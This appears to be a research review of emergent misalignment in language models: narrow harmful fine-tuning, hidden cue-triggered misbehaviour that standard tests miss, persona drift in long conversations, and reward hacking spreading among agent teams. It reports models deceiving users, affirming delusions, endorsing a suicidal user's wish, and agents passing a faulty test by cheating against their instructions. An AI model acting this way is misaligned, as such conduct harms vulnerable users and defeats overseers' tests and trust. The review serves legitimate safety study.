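In 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues could pair the harmful answers with good answers to the same questions, and models trained on the good answers barely changed. The rates of 30% and 40% after bad advice are also far above anything that odd but harmless data has produced. So harmful content clearly raises the rate, but a rate of 5% on its own is weak evidence of a malicious disposition.

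The measurements are also less precise than they look. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different threshold rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the basic effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data, such as answer length.

### Whether a bad trait feeds on itself

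A narrow dataset might do little harm at first, but the harm could grow as models train on each other's text. If a slightly misanthropic model writes text that trains the next model, each generation could be more misanthropic than the last. This matters in practice because much new text on the internet comes from models.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven traits, including misanthropy, flattery and a superstitious belief in luck. They fine-tuned a model to show a trait, had it write new examples, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those, and repeated the process. They counted a trait as growing if its score rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth round or later.

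The models' traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models wrote documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth was equally fragile when they wrote chat answers. In one case, belief in luck grew when training began with 24 examples and almost vanished when it began with 26. The models that became more extreme usually also became less coherent, and the one with the strongest belief in luck ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

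Preference training was the exception. Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained a model to prefer its own latest answers to the original model's, without going back to a fresh copy between rounds. Its mystical, gushing style and its belief in luck grew with each round, reaching the maximum in some runs. Each round rewards whatever distinguishes the latest version from the first, so a small difference can keep growing. Starting each round from a fresh copy mostly prevented this.

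Copying a disposition therefore tends to keep it at about the same strength, while repeatedly rewarding it can make it extreme. These trials used small datasets and mostly small models, so the results may not apply to pretraining on internet-scale model-written text.

### Narrow content is not the same as one person's data

In these experiments, "narrow" refers to the subject matter of the data, though the experiments are often treated as evidence about learning from few sources. A dataset can also be narrow because one person wrote it, and the two kinds of narrowness are easy to separate.

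| | One subject | Many subjects |
|---|---|---|
| One writer | GPT-4o's bad medical advice | A person's collected letters |
| Many writers | Forum answers about chemistry | Pretraining text |

Most of the strong results come from the top left cell, where the writer is a language model instructed to be wrong. All 6,000 of its examples are harmful, and hardly any human record is like that. Even a cruel man's letters would include harmless material, such as birthday wishes and household matters.

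The evidence from human writing is weaker and mixed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real vulnerable code, wrong mathematical solutions and poor answers from a public question-and-answer dataset. After they excluded models that had become incoherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. Similarly, Vetter and colleagues could not reliably corrupt models with human-written stories about villains.

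Zhang and colleagues produced broad misalignment by training models on human writing. They took chemistry questions from Stack Exchange's public archive and trained one model on the most upvoted answers and another on the most downvoted. Both became misaligned, but the model trained on downvoted answers was worse. The upvoted answers were presumably good, so part of the effect must come from something other than bad advice, perhaps the forum's blunt style. Many people wrote the answers, so having many authors did not prevent the effect.

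Researchers could separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of having a single writer by having a hundred people rewrite the same 6,000 pieces of bad advice in their own words, having one person do the same, and training a model on each version. If both models were damaged equally, the number of writers would hardly matter when all of them give harmful advice. If the single writer's version did more damage, that would be the first direct evidence that learning from one source is dangerous in itself.

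Even that experiment would start from a model pretrained on millions of people's writing, as all of these experiments did, so none of them shows what a model would become if it learned only from the narrow data. Such a model might never threaten anyone, because it would have seen no villains to imitate.

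## Whether ordinary data cancels the effect of harmful data

Experiments that mix harmful examples with ordinary ones come closest to directly testing the effect of pooling data. If a model averages its data, harmful behaviour should fall steadily in every context as the share of ordinary data grows. If it instead learns separate characters, harmful behaviour should persist in contexts that resemble the harmful examples.

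Training might favour the second outcome because it gives a lower loss. Suppose 20% of a dataset is coding questions with harmful answers and 80% is chat with good answers. A model that blended the two would give harmful answers a probability of 20% everywhere, so its loss on each one would be log₂(1/0.2), or 2.3 bits. A model that predicted harmful answers only after coding questions would have almost no loss. If the harmful share falls to 5%, the blending model's loss on each harmful answer rises to 4.3 bits. Dilution therefore makes harmful examples rarer, but learning where they occur reduces the loss on each one by more. The average reduction over the whole dataset still shrinks, from 0.72 to 0.29 bits per example, so a small enough harmful share might have no effect.

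This shortcut works only if something in the question indicates which kind of answer will follow. If the good answers were also about code, the model could not predict which kind would follow.

### How much harmful data it takes

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers from the same field, always using 6,000 examples in total. When subtly wrong health advice made up 25% of the data, it was enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Insecure code had a mild effect at 75%. At 5%, the misalignment score was zero for both.

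If training averages over the data, a little harmful data should do a little harm. A threshold below which harmful data has no effect fits better with the model inferring its character from the data, because the good answers outweigh the bad ones when the bad share is small enough. But the grader counted only answers bad enough to pass a cutoff, so the score would also have been zero if every answer had become slightly worse.

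When 5% of the examples were harmful, the test detected no change in the model, but its "toxic persona" feature was already substantially more active.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also found a threshold in GPT-4o, but a higher one. In finance, health and law, the model's moral alignment clearly worsened only when more than 75% of the training answers were wrong. Wrong code had no effect on moral alignment, whatever its share of the data. In their conclusion they warn of a dramatic loss of safety when 10% of the data is wrong, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

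Lower shares of harmful data may be enough to affect honesty. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed bad medical advice into a general set of instructions and answers. They then tested two small models for deception, such as recommending an advertisement that the model had called unethical in its own reasoning.

| Share of bad medical advice | Deception rate, Qwen | Deception rate, Llama |
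|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 25.7% |
| 2% | 22.8% | – |
| 5% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| 10% | 26.1% | 26.0% |
| 20% | 26.3% | 23.5% |
| 30% | – | 30.6% |
| 50% | – | 26.7% |

Most of the rise in Qwen had happened by the time bad advice made up 5% of the data, and Llama showed no clear trend. The percentages imply a test of about 180 questions, so Qwen's rise at 2% bad advice amounts to seven answers and could easily be chance. On a separate honesty test, data with 1% bad advice lowered Qwen's score by 25% and Llama's by 8%, relative to the original models.

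Other mixtures also failed to cancel the harm. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained two models on their own answers to 20 prompts. When a quarter to three quarters of the prompts were harmful and the rest were ordinary questions, such as how many days a leap year has, the models became more willing to fulfil harmful requests in every case but one, though the increase was smaller than with harmful prompts alone. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) added flattering answers to a real post-training dataset at shares of 10%, 25% and 50%. Clear increases in misbehaviour became only slightly more common as the share grew, at least on multiple-choice tests.

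More ordinary data usually helps, then, but the harm rarely falls in proportion.

### Harm behind a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for harm that standard tests miss. They generated thousands of recipes in which only the fish and seafood dishes were poisonous (for example, baked cod with oleander leaves and anchovy pizza with hemlock powder). They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on datasets in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were for these poisonous dishes and the rest were for safe dishes without fish.

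The researchers then asked the usual eight open-ended questions in two versions, one ordinary and one that mentioned fish or the sea. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to three of the questions after training on data that was 20% poisonous recipes.

| Question | Ordinary version | Fish or sea version |
|---|---|---|
| What to do when bored (on a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |
| How to make a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
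| Whom to invite to a (seafood) dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |

None of these questions is a request for a recipe. The model had learned to be harmful in general, but only when the prompt was related to fish. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a truthfulness test unrelated to the sea, so a developer who ran only standard tests would have seen nothing wrong.

GPT-4.1 separated the two contexts less well. It gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes, and more with 30%.

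In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with helpful chat. They tested the models with and without a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model to write its answer as Python text. The instruction was harmless, but it made the conversation look like the coding data.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No coding prompt, up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
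| Coding prompt, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Coding prompt, 20% insecure code, if harm fell in proportion | 5.6% | 9.6% |

The last row is calculated from the second row, not measured. Without the coding prompt, the harm fell much faster than averaging would imply. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code had given misaligned answers to the same eight questions 20% of the time in the original experiment. Replacing a tenth of that code with chat removed nearly all of the misalignment. With the coding prompt, the harm fell much more slowly than averaging would imply, and even a mixture with 5% insecure code produced some misaligned answers.

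Besides that exact prompt, putting the question inside a web application template also worked as a cue, and so did mentioning that the user was a professional Python programmer, though less strongly. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with both insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which many real users might make.

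On some questions, models trained on more harmful data did not always give more harmful answers. When a user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, the rate of misaligned answers fell at some points as the share of insecure code in the training data rose. On other questions, the models showed no harm until that share reached some threshold, and then harm rose suddenly. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models with different seeds at each of three shares to check that chance did not explain the peaks and troughs. Neither averaging nor selection predicts such a pattern. These results also mean a developer cannot assume that a dataset with less harmful material is safer in every situation.

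An extreme character can persist despite even heavier dilution. In one version of the Hitler experiment, researchers mixed the 90 biographical facts with 3,000 ordinary examples, so the facts made up 3% of the data, and gave all 90 the same unusual formatting instruction. The model normally called itself ChatGPT, but when asked its name in a prompt that included the formatting instruction, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

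### Containment without ordinary data

Ordinary data might teach a model when to be harmful by showing it contexts in which to behave normally. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) tested this by fine-tuning three small models without ordinary data. The training set was 1,247 pieces of harmful medical advice, each with an instruction to answer inside a pair of tags. Saxena then asked the models general questions with and without that instruction.

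| Training data | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice only | 0.0–1.0% | 12.2–22.8% |
| Harmful and good advice | 0.2–0.5% | 11.8–21.8% |

The harmful behavior was just as limited to cases with the cue when the training data contained no good examples. Adding good examples also did not weaken the behavior when the cue was present.

Saxena concludes that mixing plays no part in creating the boundary. That seems too strong, because the models had already learned during their original post-training to behave well when the tags were absent, and the contrast may have come from that earlier data. The experiment is also a weak test of dilution because it used only 423 good examples, a third as many as the harmful ones.

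Cues with similar wording could also trigger the harm. After one model learned to link harm with starting its answer "it looks like a duck", an instruction to start with "it quacks like a duck" worked at least as well. The harm was much less contained for financial advice, where the models gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time without the cue. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return are part of so much general knowledge that a model cannot easily keep them separate. If so, harm that touches many subjects should appear more often without the cue, which would make it easier to find but more damaging.

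### Training on good data afterwards

Developers can also add good data after a model has been trained on harmful data. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, then trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

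At that point, an average over all the fine-tuning data would still have been 98% harmful. The quick recovery suggests that the original Assistant was still available and that a little evidence brought it back.

On a broader set of tests, however, some kinds of misbehaviour did not return to their original level even after more training. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Good data on another subject seems to stop the harm from spreading without fully undoing the original habit of writing insecure code.

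Dubiński and colleagues tried a much longer repair, training models on 10,000 examples of helpful chat after training them on insecure code. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but with the coding prompt it still gave them 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often. That was only about ten of 2,400 answers, from eight questions asked a hundred times each of three separately trained models. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also still gave some misaligned answers with the coding prompt, and DeepSeek did so even after about 43,000 examples.

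The order of training made a big difference. When a model was trained on about 6,000 insecure examples and then 10,000 good ones, 38% of its training data was harmful, but with the coding prompt it gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time. When the two kinds were shuffled together, the rate was 22.3%, even though only 20% of the examples were harmful. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence should not matter, so this result counts against treating fine-tuning as only the accumulation of evidence about a character. It fits better with the view that later training determines how a model behaves.

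Results from more realistic training are less encouraging. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning of the kind Anthropic uses for its products. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the resulting misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the models acted on their own, as coding agents do.

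#### Explaining the harm away

Developers can change what harmful examples seem to imply about the model instead of diluting them. In the original experiment, training on insecure code appeared harmless when a user had asked for the code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when they worded the questions like the training requests, as material for a class. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

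Inoculation prompting, which means explicitly asking for the unwanted behaviour during training, had a similar weakness. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without that instruction, but they did so nearly every time when it was included, far more often than models trained without inoculation. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, led to the Hitler persona in some answers.

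A tester who did not know the training data would be unlikely to guess such a cue. In these experiments, the problem shrank but did not disappear under conditions closer to leading developers' practice, such as training a model on its own answers or including its written reasoning.

### Examples with unequal influence

The experiments so far have treated all harmful examples as equal. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each of 5,900 pieces of bad career advice contributed to misalignment in an Olmo model. They tested the estimates by retraining the model on selected parts of the data, using 12 combinations of seed and data order for each selection.

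Training on all the bad advice made 45% of the model's answers misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the advice barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Some of the bad advice therefore reduced misalignment, at least compared with the rest of the advice.

The differences were larger in small datasets. One subset with 5% of the harmful data, about 300 examples, led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another of the same size led to only 20%.

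The number of contributors is therefore a poor measure of dilution. If twenty people had each written a twentieth of the dataset, a model trained on one person's share could be three times as misaligned as a model trained on another's, with the pooled model in between. Real people's shares would presumably differ less than slices that researchers chose for their influence, but the result is still some evidence that narrow data makes the outcome more variable and that pooling protects against the worst slice. Pooling doesn't protect against advice that is bad on average. The whole dataset did slightly less damage than a random 5% of it, but was still very harmful.

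Paulo and colleagues found that overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to do more damage, but this explained only part of the difference in influence between examples, and they could not explain the rest. The ranking of examples by influence also varied between models. On advice about cars, the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.6, and on the other subjects some correlations were negative. Two runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. A company therefore could not rely on one model's ranking to identify which contributors would be dangerous for its next model.

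Good examples probably also differ in how well they counteract harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues report that Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences against emergent misalignment, and that the best was to mix in ordinary examples that a well-behaved model would be likely to write and a misaligned one would not. This fits selection, because an answer that either model would give, such as the number of days in a leap year, is little evidence of whether the model giving it would harm someone.

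#### Diluting people instead of examples

Hu and colleagues came closer to pooling data from different people. They had one language model act as a therapist and another as its clients, some with ordinary attitudes and some with biased ones. The clients rated the conversations, and the researchers fine-tuned the therapist model on the highest-rated half.

| Share of biased clients | Deception rate after fine-tuning |
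|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

Here the harm did rise roughly in proportion to the share of biased people, as averaging predicts. This may be because both kinds of client brought the same kinds of problem to the same therapist, so no obvious cue separated them. But the differences are small for a test of this size, and the test did not check for a cue. A therapist model that learned to recognise biased clients and deceive only on their behalf could have produced similar totals.

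### Mixing at the scale of pretraining

A fine-tuning mixture usually contains a few thousand examples from two clearly distinct sources. A pretraining corpus contains hundreds of billions of words or more, and both kind and cruel people write about fish, code and nearly everything else. Few topics reliably indicate harmful text, so broad cues like those in the fine-tuning experiments should be harder to learn. But the corpus also contains far more narrow cues, such as the slang of one hateful forum.

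Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide evidence at closer to this scale in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and varied only the text about AI. In two versions, about 1% of the text was machine-written documents about AI systems in difficult situations, which behaved badly in one version and well in the other. They told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action.

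| Pretraining text | Bad action, on questions the added documents covered | Bad action, on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| 1% about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI still had an effect even though 99% of the training text was other material. Documents about badly behaved AI had little effect, and none on questions they did not cover. This may be because ordinary web text already includes many depictions of villainous machines.

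The good documents also had more effect than a much larger amount of existing text. Adding well-chosen documents equal to 1% of the data worked far better than filtering out text about AI, even though the filter flagged about 9% of the corpus. As with bad career advice, the content of the examples seems to matter more than their number.

Choosing at random would give 50%, so two of these models scored close to chance, and the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that they had become malicious. The added documents were also unusually well targeted, with nearly 3,000 for each question they covered. They also described AI systems, which makes them direct evidence about the Assistant. Memoirs by violent fathers might affect the Assistant less than the same amount of text about violent AI systems.

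Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose earlier training data included text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained only on ordinary web text. This amount of post-training did not erase the effect of the earlier training data, though commercial developers do far more of it. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the one trained only on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on more examples of a bad behaviour may lead a model to represent it more clearly, which would make it easier for later training to suppress.

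## How far the default character holds over a long conversation

A chatbot that starts out moderate may not stay that way once one user has supplied most of the text it is responding to. Its parameters don't change during a conversation, but each reply draws on the whole conversation so far, up to a limit called the context window, and the model adapts to the conversation's tone and assumptions. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) note in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* that the original ChatGPT's window held about 3,000 words, while some current models can hold over a million tokens. Some also keep details about a user from one conversation to the next.

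A long conversation resembles learning from one person. Suppose the developer's instructions take up 1,000 words. After 1,000 words of conversation, they are half of the model's input, and after 49,000 words they are 2%. Models don't weigh all words equally, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that a growing conversation gradually outweighs the original instructions. The model also wrote much of the conversation itself. If it humours a user once, that reply becomes evidence about what kind of character is speaking, which makes the model more likely to humour the user again. Researchers call it "persona drift" when a model moves away from its default persona.

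The resemblance is limited because the model keeps everything it learned in training and, unless it stores notes about the user, starts the next conversation from the default persona.

### A map of characters

To measure drift from the default persona, researchers need to know where that persona is. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the personas of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 human and non-human roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. They combined each instruction with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged how well each answer expressed the role, and the researchers discarded answers that did not express it.

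A model's internal activity at each token is a long list of numbers. Lu and colleagues averaged these lists over a role's answers, so each role became one point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points differ most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variance between roles.

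The main direction was almost the same in all three models. Ghosts, bards and tricksters were at one end, and reviewers, analysts and consultants were at the other. The remaining directions were harder to interpret. In Qwen and Llama, for example, the second direction ran roughly from collective beings, such as swarms, to individuals, such as teenagers.

Finally, the researchers had each model answer the same questions in its default character, the Assistant, and located that character on the map. On each of the top ten dimensions, they measured its distance from the nearer end as a share of the range of roles, so 0 is the end and 0.50 is the middle. The Assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end on the main dimension and between 0.27 and 0.50 on the other nine.

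The default persona is therefore moderate on most dimensions but extreme in being an assistant. Averaging alone can't explain this, because an average of all the roles would not be at the edge of any dimension. Being extreme in this way seems fairly benign, since the roles least like the Assistant in Gemma and Llama include the zealot and the narcissist.

The cast includes nonhuman characters such as leviathans and swarms, so the middle of this map is not the middle of the human distribution. None of the main dimensions corresponds to cruelty or honesty either, so a position near the middle is little reassurance about either trait. The main dimension may also partly reflect how fully a model was acting, since Lu and colleagues kept some answers in which it played a role but still called itself an AI.

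Post-training apparently built the Assistant largely out of helpful people in the pool, whom the model had already learned to imitate. When Lu and colleagues ran the same answers through Gemma's base model, they got a nearly identical map. They also shifted the activity of two base models towards the Assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models then described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose.

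### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between a model's average activity as the Assistant and its average activity in the other roles. A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to its default persona at any moment. Lu and colleagues tracked this position through 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Each conversation lasted up to 15 turns, and another model played the user.

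All three models stayed close to the default character while helping with code or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI. They drifted most when users disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed them about their own nature, asked them to describe their experiences, or requested writing in a distinctive voice. Bounded tasks, technical questions and requests for edits kept the models close to it.

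A user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before, so drift is often reversible. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen act as a broker of illegal financial tips. A series of ordinary practical questions then brought it back towards the default, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

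Drift away from the Assistant made harmful answers more likely but not certain. The researchers gave each model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the role had moved the model from the Assistant, the more often it gave a harmful answer (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52), and models that stayed close to the Assistant very rarely did. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and only the demon's answers were especially harmful.

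The worst examples came from longer conversations with simulated users in distress. Qwen told one user, whose family was worried, that the user was not losing touch with reality, and it encouraged another to withdraw from other people. Llama endorsed a suicidal user's wish to leave the world behind. Lu and colleagues looked for such failures, so these cases do not show how common the failures are.

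They then limited drift with a method called activation capping, which puts a floor under the model's position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal activity, v is the direction of the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the floor. If v has length 1 and the floor is 10, a position of 7 gives a minimum of −3, and the formula raises the position to 10. A position of 12 gives a minimum of 0, so nothing changes.

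Capping Qwen and Llama at roughly the Assistant's usual position cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that try to talk a model into a harmful role. It did not lower their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversations with distressed users, the capped models encouraged the users to seek support from other people. Drift therefore seems to cause some of the harm. But the role-based prompts worked at least 65% of the time without capping, so about a quarter or more would still succeed with it.

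None of the three models was among the most capable even then, and none reasoned in writing before answering.

### Very long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short for a coding agent, which may work with one person for days. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real working sessions, mostly on software. They paused one session of 1,242 user turns at 12 points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. One model denied having preferences after the filler but chose Python after the real session.

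A judge scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like the default assistant. Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 shifted by at least 0.3 points. This qualifies Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model in its default persona, but does not contradict it, because they measured models that were still discussing code.

Across all 57 sessions, the shift was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the models were not gradually coming to resemble one particular user. A single short reminder usually restored the original tone.

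The measured size of the shift depends heavily on which model scores it. Scores from five judge models differed even on whether the average shift across the 57 sessions was towards or away from the default. Having a favourite programming language is harmless, so these results are better evidence that a model's manner changes than that its dispositions become dangerous.

### Users with delusions

Conversations that reinforce a user's delusions are a more serious test. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and such claims were much more common in longer conversations. Long conversations may lead chatbots to make these claims, but the claims may also keep users talking.

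Nicholls and colleagues avoided this problem by giving five models the same history. It was a 116-turn conversation with an earlier chatbot, in which a researcher played a user who gradually became convinced that reality was a simulation. The models answered new messages after reading all, part or none of it. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to respond worse as the history grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly to protect the user.

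The same conversation can affect a model in opposite ways. It shows how the chatbot has been talking, which encourages the model to continue in the same way, but it also shows that the user is becoming unwell. A caring character should respond differently as signs of this accumulate, so its answers can change even if its disposition is stable.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) found similarly large differences between models. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user sliding into psychosis. Three Claude 4.5 models began to treat the situation as a possible mental health problem between the third and sixth messages. Two versions of GPT-5.1 did so at the seventh and fourteenth, six other models did so at the twenty-first or later, and four never did. Each model had only one conversation, so the exact order may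 be partly due to chance. Even after recognizing the possible problem, neither version of GPT-5.1 ever suggested taking a break from the chatbot.

Real conversations give the clearest evidence that length itself matters. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed conversations from 18 users who had experienced delusions. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the models' rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

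In a small, informal study, *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) found that models correctly criticised delusional claims shown to them on their own but affirmed the same claims in conversation. This suggests that models can recognise delusions even when they affirm them. Prompting the models to be honest made them push back, but only for a few turns. Luthra proposes, but has not tested, that one correction cannot outweigh all the model's earlier agreement.

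### Whether drift has lessened

Newer models handle these conversations better in some respects, but not consistently. In the replayed conversations of Moore and colleagues, the rate of delusion-related behaviour rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to 50.3% for the newer GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Larger or longer-reasoning models were not consistently better either.

The most recent models differ widely. When Ding and colleagues extended their tests in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points on their three-point scale and GPT-6 hardly at all, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between. Yet Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 was about as safe over several turns as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Apparently, a model's tone can change a lot without a similar change in harmful behaviour.

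*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested 16 models, including four from September 2026, on real conversations, checking for faults such as flattery and speaking as if human. The best, Grok 4.7, failed at least one check in 39% of conversations, compared with 32% of single opening messages. Part of that gap arises because a conversation has more replies in which to fail. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked fifth on opening messages but eleventh on whole conversations, so a short test can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in a long conversation.

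The developer may matter more than the release date. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) tested 15 models with the role-played morality questionnaire that Costa and Vicente later used on fine-tuned models. It measured how consistently each model answered when playing the same person, and how much its answers changed from one person to another. The most consistent model was about 33 times as consistent as the least, and the company that made the model accounted for 96% of the variation in consistency (on a logarithmic scale). The models differed only 1.6-fold in how much their answers changed between people.

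Costa and colleagues infer that post-training mostly determines how steadily a model holds a character, while pretraining determines how far its characters differ. This fits the idea that many people's data gives a model its range of characters and later training holds it to one. But companies differ in their pretraining data as well as their post-training, and the models were tested on single questions, not long conversations. The researchers also allowed very little randomness in the answers, which magnifies the differences in consistency.

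### One partner

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both debaters were copies of the same model, their writing settled into patterns characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. When the debaters were different models, their writing became more alike, but some models changed more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5's partners moved towards its habits, such as commenting on the debate itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

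Conversation partners who share a trait may amplify it. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's finding that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, they moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude to mystical symbols in more than 90% of conversations. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies with a slightly stronger version of what it just read. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth reply would be about 17 times as effusive as the starting point. A trait too mild to notice in ordinary use could become extreme this way, with no change to the model's training.

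### A few teammates

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads among AI agents (models that carry out tasks using tools such as a file editor). The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. Their instructions forbade tricks to get past the test, but the agents could report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

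One accepted cheat had most of the effect in all three models in which Vaid varied the number:

| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

GPT-5.6-luna's high starting rate probably comes from a sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Agents seem to treat acceptance as a form of permission. But the example also matters because it shows agents how to cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated.

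On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The habit therefore depended mostly on the conversation history rather than on a change in the model.

Warnings from teammates can also reduce cheating. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated, but only 12 did so after one honest agent's warning and 2 after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. Some models may not need them. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

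Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Whether learning from more teammates is safer depends on how an agent learns from them. Suppose each teammate has an independent 1% chance of cheating.

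| Teammates in view | Chance that at least one cheats | Chance that most of them cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 6 | 6% | 1 in 7 million |
| 100 | 63% | practically zero |

A larger group makes an agent safer if it does what most of its teammates do, but more dangerous if it copies any cheat it sees. Vaid's agents were closer to the second kind, since one accepted cheat produced most of the effect and two more added little.

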